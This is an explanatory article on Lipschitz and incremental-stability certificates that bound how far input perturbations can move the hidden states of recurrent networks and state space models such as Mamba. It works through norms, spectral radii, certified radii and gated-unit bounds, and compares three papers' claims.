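# Lipschitz certificates for recurrent hidden states: bounding how far a small input perturbation can move them

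## The hidden state, the perturbation and the claim a certificate makes

A recurrent neural network takes a sequence one element at a time. Between elements it keeps a vector, the hidden state, through which earlier inputs affect later outputs. State space models such as Mamba, a family that developers use for long texts and continuous data streams, work in the same way. The model starts from some vector $h_0$ and applies one function again and again:

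$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$. An output layer turns the hidden state into a forecast, a score or the next layer's input.

Because the hidden state feeds back into itself, a small change to one input can affect later steps. The effect can fade within a few steps, persist for thousands, or grow. To study this, we compare two runs of the model, one on the original sequence (the nominal run) and one on a slightly changed sequence (the perturbed run). The state gap is the distance between the two hidden states at the same step. A certificate is a proven upper bound on that gap, or on the resulting change in output, that holds for every perturbation in a stated set. A Lipschitz certificate guarantees that the output changes by at most a constant $L$ times the size of the input change.

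Such bounds matter when a model's inputs are noisy or someone could alter them slightly. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, study networks that predict water levels in connected tanks, with controllers in mind. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies small classifiers that screen prompts for a language model. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, work on limit order books, the running lists of buy and sell offers on an exchange. All three papers prove bounds on how much an input change can affect the model, but their numbers are not comparable because each paper bounds a different quantity under different conditions.

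### Four kinds of recurrence

The classical recurrent network applies a fixed nonlinearity, usually the hyperbolic tangent, to a weighted sum of the previous hidden state and the new input. In Hamelbeck and Schiffer's notation,

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b), \qquad y_t = W_{\text{out}} h_t + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The transition matrix $W_h$ multiplies the previous hidden state at each step. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so only $W_h$ can amplify an existing gap.

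A gated network also computes, at each step, what share of the old hidden state to keep. The gated recurrent unit has the form

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\odot h_{t-1} + g_t \odot v_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The gate $g_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, and the candidate $v_t$, a tanh expression, both depend on $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. (Some papers swap the roles of $g_t$ and $1-g_t$.) A change of input therefore moves the new content and also the share of the old content that survives. The long short-term memory network, an older gated design, carries two vectors from step to step, and a bound has to track both.

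A linear state space model with fixed coefficients drops the nonlinearity:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad s_t = C h_t + D x_t.$$

Designers often obtain $A$ and $B$ from a continuous-time system and a step size $\Delta$, the length of time that one step represents. The difference $e_t$ between the perturbed and nominal hidden states satisfies $e_t = A e_{t-1} + B d_t$, where $d_t$ is the change of input at step $t$. The nominal input does not appear in this equation, so how far a perturbation moves the state does not depend on the input sequence it is added to. The other three forms lack this property.

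A selective model, such as Mamba, computes its step size and its input and output matrices from the input. Humphries and Midgley write one coordinate of its hidden state, which they call a cell, as a weighted average:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1-a_t)\,c_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a positive decay rate fixed by training, and $c_t$ is the value the current input pulls the cell towards. (The released Mamba code uses a slightly different input term.) Mamba resembles a gated network, and Gu and Dao, who introduced it, proved that a special case of it is a gated recurrence. It differs in that $\Delta_t$ comes from the layer's input and not from the hidden state, so the recurrence is linear in $h$ for any input sequence.

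The hidden-state update is not linear in the input, though. Suppose both runs have $h_{t-1}=0$ and $c_t=1$, and the perturbation changes only $\lambda\Delta_t$, from 0.1 to 0.2. The new hidden state is then about 0.095 in the original run and 0.181 in the perturbed run. The gap of 0.086 arises because the two runs move from the same state towards the same target at different speeds.

### Norms, the spectral radius and the Lipschitz constant

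The Euclidean norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and the sup-norm is its largest absolute coordinate. The vector $(3,4)$ has Euclidean norm 5 and sup-norm 4. Each vector norm induces a matrix norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the sup-norm, this is the largest row sum of absolute entries, so the matrix with rows $(0.5, 0.4)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ has norm 0.9. For the Euclidean norm, the induced norm is called the spectral norm and equals the largest singular value. A diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 0.5 and 0.9 has spectral norm 0.9.

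The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues, and it governs many multiplications where a norm governs one. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both induced norms equal 2, since $A$ sends $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$. Both eigenvalues are 0, so the spectral radius is 0, and $A^2$ is the zero matrix. A gap can therefore double in one step but must be zero after two. In general, the powers of a matrix converge to zero exactly when its spectral radius is below 1. An induced norm below 1 guarantees this but is not necessary.

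Thapliyal overstates the point by claiming, in the paper's main proposition, that a row-sum norm of 1 or more makes the range of reachable states grow without bound. The matrix above is a counterexample. If an adversary shifts each coordinate by at most $\delta$ at every step, the second coordinate moves by at most $\delta$ and the first by at most $3\delta$, however long the sequence. The model is even contracting, which means that in some norm, two runs with the same input move closer at every step. One such norm is $\max(|h_1|, 4|h_2|)$, in which $A$ at least halves the norm of every vector. Finding a suitable norm is often a large part of the work of proving contraction.

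The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a stated set, in stated norms. For $3x$ it is 3. The set matters because $x^2$ has a Lipschitz constant of 10 on the interval from 0 to 5 but no finite one on the whole line. The Lipschitz constant of a linear map is its induced norm. A classifier's predicted label jumps at a decision boundary, so the label has no finite Lipschitz constant as a function of the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, therefore applies the term to the scores from which the classifier picks its label.

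### Proofs bound the worst case from above, attacks from below

For a given model, output and set of allowed perturbations, the worst case $W$ is the largest change in the output that any allowed perturbation can cause, or the limit these changes approach if there is no largest one. Nobody can compute $W$ for most models. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, cite Virmaux and Scaman's result that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and probably none exists.

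What one can do is close in on $W$ from both sides. An attack is a search for a bad perturbation. Whatever it turns up is an actual pair of runs, so the change it produces is at most $W$. A certificate is an argument about all allowed perturbations at once, so its bound is at least $W$:

$$\text{largest change found} \;\le\; W \;\le\; \text{certified bound}.$$

The gap between a certified Lipschitz constant and the largest value found by an attack varies widely. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 small tanh networks and compared certified constants with the values found by gradient search. On average the two differed by less than 1 per cent for sequences of length 1 and by about 30 per cent for long ones, so the true constants, which lie between them, are known fairly well. Random sampling, even with ten million samples, gave consistently lower values than gradient search, and the shortfall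 grew with sequence length, so a low value can result from a weak attack.

At the other extreme, Humphries and Midgley report certificates for Mamba blocks that are about 300,000 to 3.2 million times larger than the highest sensitivity they found with attacks. The certificates are valid upper bounds and the attacks give valid lower bounds, so the actual sensitivity could lie anywhere between them.

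For the same reason, a failure to certify does not show that a harmful perturbation exists. Thapliyal propagates an interval for each coordinate of the hidden state to get an interval for the score. This interval contains every possible score, but it can be wider than the true range when coordinates move together. Thapliyal is therefore wrong to treat it as exact, and an interval containing zero does not imply that some perturbation flips the label. For example, suppose two coordinates both equal the current input and the score is their difference. The score is always zero, but if the input can vary by $\delta$ in either direction, interval arithmetic treats the coordinates as independent and returns the interval $[-2\delta, 2\delta]$.

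### From a margin to a certified radius

A bound on how far scores can move becomes a statement about a decision once it meets the margin, the difference between the highest score and the runner-up. Let the classifier give scores $F_1(x), \dots, F_K(x)$, let $y$ be the predicted class and $m$ the margin, and let the map from input to scores have Lipschitz constant $L$ in Euclidean norms. A perturbation $d$ changes the score vector by some $v$ with $\lVert v\rVert_2 \le L\lVert d\rVert_2$. The lead of class $y$ over a rival $j$ changes by $v_y - v_j$. This is the inner product of $v$ with a vector that has 1 in place $y$, $-1$ in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and the length of that vector is $\sqrt{2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

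$$v_y - v_j \;\ge\; -\sqrt{2}\,\lVert v\rVert_2 \;\ge\; -\sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert d\rVert_2.$$

The lead was at least $m$ to begin with, so it stays positive as long as

$$\lVert d\rVert_2 \;<\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius, the perturbation size below which the decision provably cannot change. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this bound in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, a paper on certifying image classifiers.

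With a margin of 2 and $L=10$, the radius is $2/(10\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.14. Leaving out the $\sqrt{2}$ would give 0.2, a radius the certificate does not prove. A perturbation of size 0.15 may move the score vector by 1.5, and if the movement splits evenly, the top score falls by 1.06 and the runner-up rises by 1.06, which is enough to eliminate the margin of 2.

The factor depends on the norm and on the output. Brau and colleagues state the general rule. For sup-norms, it gives a radius of $m/(2L)$, where $L$ is now the sup-norm Lipschitz constant, which generally has a different value. A classifier with a single score and a threshold at zero needs no factor, so its radius is the absolute score divided by $L$.

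If the last layer is linear, treating each rival class separately can give a larger certified radius. For the certificates in their experiments, Tsuzuku and colleagues replace $\sqrt{2}L$ with $L'\lVert w_y - w_j\rVert_2$, where $L'$ is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer and $w_y$, $w_j$ are the two classes' weight vectors. Suppose $L'=10$, the margin is 2, and there are two classes with $w_y=(1,0)$ and $w_j=(0.8,0.6)$. The difference between the weight vectors has length 0.63, so the radius is about 0.32. In the general formula, $L$ is $L'$ times the spectral norm of the last layer, about 1.34, which gives a radius of 0.11. The general formula's radius is smaller because it doesn't account for how much of a change in the hidden state can move both scores together, leaving their difference the same.

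An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, which is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance. Tsuzuku and colleagues split the gap between the two bounds into three factors for an image classifier without regularisation. Replacing the true Lipschitz constant with a computed upper bound shrank the radius by a factor of 39.9, and using one constant for all inputs instead of a local one shrank it by a factor of 1.13. A factor of 1.82 remained between the local radius and the smallest successful attack. The split is approximate because they had to estimate the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, but nearly all the gap in that network came from the computation of $L$.

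A margin is little evidence of robustness without a Lipschitz constant. On one image in Brau and colleagues' tutorial, a standard network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. The inequality then implies that $L$ for that network is at least $10.2/(\sqrt{2}\times 0.07)$, roughly 100.

A certified radius does not show that a decision is correct. If a model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong nearby. Certified percentages therefore depend on how misclassified examples are treated. Brau and colleagues report the share of all test examples that are both correct and certified. Thapliyal reports that training with a penalty on the transition norm raises the certified fraction from 41 to 59 per cent, but defines that fraction over correctly classified examples only. For a classifier with 80 per cent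 accuracy, 59 per cent of the correct examples would be 47 per cent of all examples.

### The choices that fix a claim

A scalar model shows how much the hidden state's possible movement depends on the perturbation set. In the model $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, the original and perturbed runs both start at zero, and we compare their hidden states after 100 steps.

| Allowed change of input | Largest change of $h_{100}$ |
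|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ at the first step only | $0.00003\,\varepsilon$ |
| $\varepsilon$ at the last step only | $\varepsilon$ |
| Euclidean norm $\varepsilon$ over the whole sequence | $2.29\,\varepsilon$ |
| up to $\varepsilon$ at every step | $10\,\varepsilon$ |

Every entry is the exact worst case up to rounding, so loose bounds explain none of the differences between them. "The Lipschitz constant" of this model could mean any of the four.

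Converting between norms is valid but can loosen the bound. A limit of $\varepsilon$ on each of $T$ scalar steps allows a Euclidean size of $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$. At $T=100$ that is $10\varepsilon$, and multiplying by the Euclidean constant 2.29 gives a bound of $22.9\varepsilon$, more than twice the true worst case of $10\varepsilon$. At $T=10{,}000$ the true worst case is still $10\varepsilon$, but the converted bound rises to $229\varepsilon$, entirely because of the conversion. In the other direction, a Euclidean radius of 0.14 for the whole sequence protects against per-step changes of 0.014 over 100 steps and 0.0014 over 10,000. With $n$ numbers per step, the factor becomes $\sqrt{nT}$. For example, twenty tokens with 768 numbers each, every number free to move by 0.01, allow a Euclidean size of 1.24.

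Where the perturbation enters matters as much. Thapliyal's adversary shifts the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, rather than editing text. Humphries and Midgley perturb the input of a Mamba block after layer normalisation, an operation that centres a vector and divides it by its standard deviation. A constant vector has standard deviation zero, and only a small offset in the denominator prevents division by zero, so normalisation greatly magnifies changes near such vectors. In one of their trained models, the sup-norm of the normalisation's derivative is at most 3.9 at inputs from the data but about 653 at a constant input. A guarantee for every raw input must use the larger factor, so a sup-norm radius of 0.1 at the normalised input shrinks to at most 0.00015 at the raw one.

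A certificate for a fixed length may also give no useful bound for longer runs. If the 0.9 in the scalar model is replaced by 1.01 and the input can change by up to $\varepsilon$ at every step, the largest change in the hidden state is about $170\varepsilon$ after 100 steps and about 2.1 million times $\varepsilon$ after 1,000. Hamelbeck and Schiffer certify the last output of a sequence of given length. To cover the earlier outputs, they repeat the calculation for each shorter length and take the largest result. This bounds every output separately, but the guarantee for the Euclidean norm of all $N$ output changes together is weaker by a factor of up to $\sqrt{N}$. Humphries and Midgley's bound holds at every length, which suits a model that trains on windows of 100 market events and then runs on an endless stream.

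Most certificates assume that both runs start from the same hidden state. If they start from different states, the initial gap adds a term that shrinks as the transitions multiply. In the scalar model with transition 0.9, 35 per cent of the gap remains after 10 steps and 0.003 per cent after 100, so the term is negligible for a long stream. In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly restarts its model from an estimated state, so the initial gap may be the main source of error. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore count the initial state as part of the perturbed input. Their constants are largest for the shortest sequences and level off by about the tenth step.

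A local certificate holds around one input sequence, while a data-free certificate is computed from the weights alone and holds for every input the model can receive. The slope of tanh is at most 1 over all inputs, but only 0.07 at the point 2. A local certificate around that point has to cover the whole neighbourhood, so for changes of up to 0.5 it uses 0.18, the slope at 1.5. Local bounds can be much tighter than data-free ones. Humphries and Midgley's local bound is at most 12.7 times what their attacks find for small perturbations, compared with 300,000 times or more for the data-free bound. However, a local certificate has to be computed again for each new sequence.

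Side by side, the three papers' claims look like this:

| | Hamelbeck and Schiffer | Thapliyal | Humphries and Midgley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed vector | model input and initial state | token embeddings | normalised input of one block |
| Limit on its size | Euclidean, everything stacked | sup-norm, at every step | sup-norm, at every step |
| Length | fixed | fixed; any, if the row-sum norm of $A$ is below 1 | any |
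| Starting states | may differ | equal | equal for a block; may differ for one cell |
| Inputs covered | all | one sequence | all |
| Bounded quantity | last output | classifier score | block output before the residual connection |

Thapliyal's certificate is local only because the score depends on the sequence. The model is linear, so the score interval has the same width for every sequence of a given length.

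### Checking someone else's certificate

- Find the vector that the perturbation changes. If an adversary controls something earlier in the pipeline, ask for the Lipschitz constant of the layers in between, over the same set of inputs.
- Write down the norm and whether the limit applies per step or to the whole sequence. Check that the margin formula and $L$ use the same norms.
- Put the longest sequence that the deployed model will meet into the bound and see whether the number is still useful.
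- Ask whether the hidden state is ever reset or estimated in use. If so, a bound for equal starting states is incomplete.
- For a local certificate, check that it covers the full neighbourhood. A gradient at the centre is only an estimate.
- See what the bound is on: a hidden state, one block's output, a score or a decision. For a percentage, find the denominator.
- Make sure that every norm in the calculation is itself an upper bound. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches it from below, as Brau and colleagues warn, and stopping early inflates the certified radius.
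- Look for an attack result under the same conditions. An attack that beats the certificate refutes it.

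## The basic bound from transition and input norms

The simplest certificate for a hidden state needs two Lipschitz constants. The constant $a$ bounds how strongly the previous hidden state affects the next one when the input is fixed, and $b$ bounds how strongly the input affects the next hidden state when the previous one is fixed. Both must hold for every state and input that the original and perturbed runs can reach. Below, $e_t$ is the size of the gap between the two runs' hidden states at step $t$, and each input changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

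With primes for the perturbed run, the difference between the new hidden states splits into two parts:

$$f(h',x')-f(h,x) = \big[f(h',x')-f(h',x)\big] + \big[f(h',x)-f(h,x)\big].$$

Only the input differs in the first bracket, so its norm is at most $b\varepsilon$. Only the hidden state differs in the second, so its norm is at most $a\,e_{t-1}$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$e_t \le a\,e_{t-1} + b\,\varepsilon.$$

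Applying this to $e_{t-1}$, then to $e_{t-2}$ and so on back to the start, we get

$$e_t \le a^t e_0 + b\,\varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{t-1}).$$

The term $a^k b\varepsilon$ bounds the remaining effect of an input change made $k$ steps ago. The sum in brackets equals $(1-a^t)/(1-a)$, or $t$ if $a=1$. For two runs that start from the same state, with $b=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is as follows.

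| $a$ | after 10 steps | after 100 steps | after 1,000 steps | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.048 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | none |
| 1.05 | 0.063 | 13 | $1.5\times10^{20}$ | none |

The bound converges to $b\varepsilon/(1-a)$ when $a < 1$, grows linearly when $a = 1$, and grows exponentially when $a > 1$. After ten steps, the four values are still within a factor of two of each other, so for short sequences it hardly matters whether $a$ is above or below 1. For long sequences, a small error in $a$ can loosen the bound substantially. If the true constant is 0.99 and the best provable one is 0.995, the limit doubles.

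This bound is the best possible given only $a$ and $b$, because the scalar model $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b x_t$ attains it when every input shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction. When the bound is loose for a real network, it is because $a$ and $b$ are worst cases over states, inputs and directions that never occur together.

If the constants differ from step to step, products of the $a_t$ replace the powers of $a$, and the bound can still shrink over time despite a few steps with $a_t$ above 1 if the other factors are small enough. Once the perturbation stops, only the first term of the bound remains, so the gap is multiplied by at most $a$ at each step. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, define a recovery time on this basis as the number of steps, after the inputs agree again, until the output gap falls below a tolerance and stays there. In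 the example, a gap of 0.05 falls below 0.001 within 38 steps at $a=0.9$, while a gap of 0.5 at $a=0.99$ may need 619 steps.

### Why the spectral radius cannot replace the norm

For a linear model with fixed coefficients, $a$ is the norm of the transition matrix $A$ and $b$ the norm of the input matrix $B$. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

which describes two units in a chain, the second feeding the first. Its spectral radius is 0.9 and its Euclidean norm is about 1.53. It is tempting to use 0.9 for $a$, since the powers of $A$ do shrink to zero, but they grow first:

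$$A^k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^k & k\,0.9^{k-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^k \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the gap starts as 1 in the second coordinate, the first coordinate's gap peaks at 3.87 at steps 9 and 10, and the state gap stays above its starting value through step 34. The supposed bound $0.9^t$ would give 0.39 at step 9, about a tenth of the actual gap. Replacing the entry 1 with 1,000 leaves the spectral radius at 0.9 but raises the peak to about 3,900. So the spectral radius alone gives no bound at any finite time.

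The norm gives a valid bound, but it is too loose to be useful. After 100 steps, $1.53^{100}$ is about $3\times10^{18}$, whereas the largest entry of $A^{100}$ is 0.003.

When the transition changes over time, the spectral radius fails even in the long run. Take the earlier matrix that doubles a gap and then erases it, together with its transpose, which also has spectral radius 0:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

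Their product $A_1A_2$ has an eigenvalue of 4, so a model that alternates between them can quadruple a gap every two steps. The joint spectral radius is the right measure here because it is the largest long-run growth rate per step over all orders in which the matrices can occur. *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses it in place of the ordinary spectral radius for models that switch between several matrices. *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius* notes that it is hard to compute. Like the ordinary spectral radius, the joint spectral radius describes only long-run growth.

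### Changing the norm

A better norm rescues the first example. Multiply the second coordinate by 20 before measuring, which means using $\lVert Sh\rVert_2$ with $S=\mathrm{diag}(1,20)$. In the rescaled coordinates the transition is

$$SAS^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose Euclidean norm is about 0.925. The gap, measured this way, shrinks at every step when the inputs agree.

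A user will usually want the answer in the original norm. Since $\lVert h\rVert_2 \le \lVert Sh\rVert_2 \le 20\,\lVert h\rVert_2$, converting into the new norm and back costs a factor of 20:

$$\lVert A^t\rVert_2 \le 20\times 0.925^t.$$

If the input change pushes the hidden state by up to 0.005 in any direction at each step, as in the table above, the bound settles at about 1.34, while the true worst case is about 0.51. With the plain norm, the bound would be roughly $3\times10^{16}$ after 100 steps.

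The scaling that makes the gap shrink fastest does not always give the smallest bound. Scaling by 10 instead of 20 raises the norm to 0.951 but halves the conversion factor, so the bound falls to about 1.03. Scaling by 5 leaves the norm slightly above 1, which gives no bound. Computing $b$ directly in the new norm, as the norm of $SB$, can also tighten the bound. If the input enters only through the first coordinate, which the scaling does not change, the factor of 20 disappears and the bound is 0.067, close to the true value of 0.05.

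One can write the same idea with a positive definite matrix $P=S^\top S$ and the weighted norm $\lVert h\rVert_P=\sqrt{h^\top P h}$. The transition has norm at most $a$ in this norm exactly when

$$A^\top P A \preceq a^2 P,$$

meaning that $a^2P - A^\top PA$ has no negative eigenvalue. Applied to the difference between two runs with the same inputs, the function $V(h)=h^\top Ph$ then falls at least by the factor $a^2$ per step. Control theorists call such a $V$ a quadratic Lyapunov function. In the example $P=\mathrm{diag}(1,400)$, and the conversion factor is the square root of the ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues.

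A suitable $P$ always exists for a single fixed matrix with spectral radius below 1. If the transitions change, the same $P$ has to work for all of them, and we can search for one with a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimisation.

*BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control, defines contraction with a constant $K\ge1$ and a rate $\rho<1$. A certificate that gives only $\rho$ omits the conversion factor $K$, which was 20 in the example. The same paper stresses that contraction alone does not quantify sensitivity to different inputs. The model $h_t=0.5h_{t-1}+1000x_t$ halves any existing gap at each step, but a steady input change of 0.01 moves its hidden state by 20.

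### Networks with tanh

For the classical network, any two numbers $u$ and $v$ satisfy $\tanh u-\tanh v=d\,(u-v)$ for some slope $d$ between 0 and 1. So after $W_h$ and $W_x$ are applied to the difference between the runs, tanh shrinks each coordinate of the result or leaves it unchanged. This cannot increase the Euclidean norm or the sup-norm, so $a=\lVert W_h\rVert$ and $b=\lVert W_x\rVert$ are valid. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) includes the same requirement, that the recurrent matrix have norm below 1, in its conditions for echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and fixed.

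The slopes depend on the hidden state and the input, so a tanh network behaves like a linear model with changing transitions $D_tW_h$, where $D_t$ is the diagonal matrix of slopes. The spectral radius of $W_h$ is therefore no guide. Take

$$W_h = c\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose square is zero for every $c$. With $c=2$, a constant input can hold the first unit near zero, where its slope is 1, and the second near saturation, where its slope is 0.1. The transition $D_tW_h$ then has an eigenvalue of 1.8, and a small gap can grow by 80 per cent a step although the spectral radius of $W_h$ is 0.

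Weighted norms need more care here than in the linear case. A norm that scales each coordinate separately is safe, because shrinking a coordinate cannot increase it, but shrinking a coordinate can increase a norm that mixes coordinates. For example, if $\lVert h\rVert_P^2=h_1^2-1.8\,h_1h_2+h_2^2$, the vector $(1,1)$ has norm about 0.45, and shrinking its second coordinate to zero raises the norm to 1.

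*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this restriction rules out. If the activation's slope is known only to lie between $-1$ and 1, the paper's condition for a discrete-time network holds exactly when some diagonal weighting brings the norm of $W_h$ below 1. Functions such as tanh also never decrease, and a condition that uses this fact admits strictly more weight matrices.

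The matrix above with $c=0.6$ shows how ruling out negative slopes lets a condition accept more matrices. Its Euclidean norm is 1.2, and no diagonal weighting brings the norm below 1. An activation that flipped the sign of the second unit would produce a transition with eigenvalue 1.2, so a condition that allows negative slopes has to reject the matrix. But the slope of tanh is never negative. In the norm whose square is $(h_1+h_2)^2+0.1\,(h_1-h_2)^2$, every transition that tanh can produce shrinks the gap to at most 63 per cent of its size. A bound based only on $\lVert W_h\rVert$ would grow exponentially even though the network contracts quickly.

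### Gates that react to the perturbation

For a gated recurrent unit, the one-step inequality also has to cover the movement of the gate. Let $z_t$ be the share of the old hidden state that the unit keeps ($1-g_t$ in the earlier notation) and $v_t$ the candidate, as before. Many papers call a gate in the position of $z_t$ the forget gate. For one coordinate, with the time index dropped on the right, the difference between the two runs is

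$$h_t'-h_t = z'(h'-h) + (z'-z)(h-v) + (1-z')(v'-v).$$

The first part is what remains of the old gap between the two runs, the second arises because the runs mix old and new content in different proportions, and the third is the change in the new content.

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, bound each part in the sup-norm. Hidden state and candidate both lie between $-1$ and 1, so $|h-v|$ is at most 2. The sigmoid function that produces the gate has slope at most $1/4$, so the gate moves by at most $\tfrac14(\lVert U_z\rVert e_{t-1}+\lVert W_z\rVert\varepsilon)$, where $U_z$ and $W_z$ are its weights on the hidden state and the input. Let $\kappa$ bound how far the candidate moves per unit of state gap. Then the one-step inequality holds with

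$$a = z + \tfrac12\lVert U_z\rVert + (1-z)\,\kappa.$$

Subtracting $z$ from both sides of $a<1$ and dividing by $1-z$ turns it into

$$\frac{\lVert U_z\rVert}{2(1-z)} + \kappa < 1.$$

This has to hold at the largest value $\bar z$ that the gate can take, so the condition contains the factor $1/(1-\bar z)$. Bonassi and colleagues use a slightly smaller number than 2 for $|h-v|$, but their condition has the same structure. A unit that keeps 99 per cent of its state shrinks a gap by at most 1 per cent per step, so the change in the gate must add less than 1 per cent of the gap. Even with $\kappa=0$, $\lVert U_z\rVert$ must be below 0.2 if $\bar z=0.9$, and below 0.02 if $\bar z=0.99$.

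The bound can be much larger when the gate reacts to the perturbation. Let the gate range from 0.1 to 0.9, let $\kappa=0.5$, and let the candidate move by 1 per unit of input change. If the gate does not react, the gap settles at no more than $2\varepsilon$, whatever the gate's value. If it reacts with $\lVert U_z\rVert=0.08$ and $\lVert W_z\rVert=0.5$, then at $z=0.9$ the constants are $a=0.99$ and $b=0.35$, and the limit is $35\varepsilon$. Bonassi and colleagues' proof gives $115\varepsilon$ because it takes the largest $a$ and the largest $b$ separately, though they occur at opposite ends of the gate's range. We can instead use the largest value of $b/(1-a)$ over that range, which is 35. If the gap is at most $35\varepsilon$ at one step, the inequality keeps it there at the next.

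The bound on the gate is usually crude. Bonassi and colleagues apply the sigmoid to the largest absolute row sum of the gate's weights and biases. If that sum is $s$, then $1/(1-\bar z)=1+e^s$, so the factor grows exponentially with the size of the weights. It is 21 for $s=3$ and about 2,980 for $s=8$. In their experiments on a simulated system of four water tanks, they trained one network with a penalty that enforced the condition and one without. The two fitted the test data almost equally well, 97.05 against 97.21 per cent, but the unconstrained network missed the condition by more than 3,000, where anything above 0 is a failure. The exponential growth of the factor helps explain such a large miss. I'd be wary of reading that figure as a measure of the unconstrained network's sensitivity, which the experiment did not test. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems*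 (2025) also calls these conditions conservative because they rest on worst-case norms and global Lipschitz constants.

Results of this kind usually appear under the name incremental input-to-state stability. A model has this property if any two of its runs satisfy

$$e_t \le \beta(e_0,t) + \gamma\Big(\max_k \lVert x_k'-x_k\rVert\Big),$$

where $\beta$ falls to zero as $t$ grows, and $\gamma$ is continuous, increasing and zero at zero. The unrolled inequality with $a<1$ is an instance, with $\beta=a^te_0$ and $\gamma=b\varepsilon/(1-a)$. The definition itself is much weaker, since $\gamma(\varepsilon)=1000\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ would also qualify. A certificate needs the actual functions, which have to come from the proof. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) gives a test in the form of a matrix inequality for a broad class of recurrent networks.

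In the long short-term memory network, the hidden vector $h_t$ stays between $-1$ and 1, but the second vector, the cell $c_t$, does not. If its forget gate is at most $\bar\sigma_f$ and each step adds at most $\bar\sigma_i\bar\phi_c$, the geometric sum puts its ceiling at

$$\bar c = \frac{\bar\sigma_i\,\bar\phi_c}{1-\bar\sigma_f}.$$

The cell's contents multiply any change in the forget gate, so the bound on the gap depends on the ceiling on those contents. The factor 1/(1 − f), where f is the forget gate's value, appears again, this time because a cell that forgets slowly can hold large values.

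Yoshihara and colleagues collect the constants in a two-by-two matrix that acts on the gaps in the cell and hidden vectors, and prove incremental stability if its spectral radius is below 1. This condition suffices because the same matrix bounds the gaps at every step. For finite times, they multiply the power of the spectral radius by an explicit factor. For the matrix $A$ with 0.9 on the diagonal and 1 above it, their formula gives 3.91 at step 9, which matches the norm of $A^9$ to two decimals.

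Repeating the calculation also tightens the constants. An upper bound on the hidden vector gives tighter bounds on the gates, which in turn tighten the bound on the hidden vector. Over 20 randomly initialised models, 20 rounds lowered the spectral radius by 32 per cent on average, and all the models then met the condition. On networks trained to predict water levels in two tanks, the recovery-time bound improved much less.

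### Bounded states can still be far apart

Ordinary (non-incremental) input-to-state stability limits the size of the hidden state in a single run. It is easier to prove but barely constrains the state gap. Every hidden-state coordinate of a tanh network lies between $-1$ and 1 whatever the weights are, which implies only that two runs differ by at most 2 in each coordinate. In the table at the start of this section, the bound for $a=1.05$ passes 2 after 63 steps, and from then on it is worse than this trivial limit.

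*A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2016) describes a long short-term memory network with two units and random weights that was chaotic when run without input. Runs that started within $10^{-7}$ of each other diverged strongly after about 50 steps, though the hidden states stayed bounded. A 228-unit network trained on news text was also chaotic when its inputs were zero, but on real text, its runs converged after about 70 steps even when they started far apart. A data-free certificate that allows zero inputs must therefore cover the chaotic behaviour, however well the network behaves on text.

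To avoid such behaviour, Laurent and von Brecht proposed the Chaos-Free Network:

$$h_t = f_t\odot\tanh(h_{t-1}) + i_t\odot\tanh(Wx_t+b).$$

The new content depends only on the input, but the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ still depend on the hidden state. For the version without the bias $b$, there is a proof that the hidden state always decays to zero when the input is zero.

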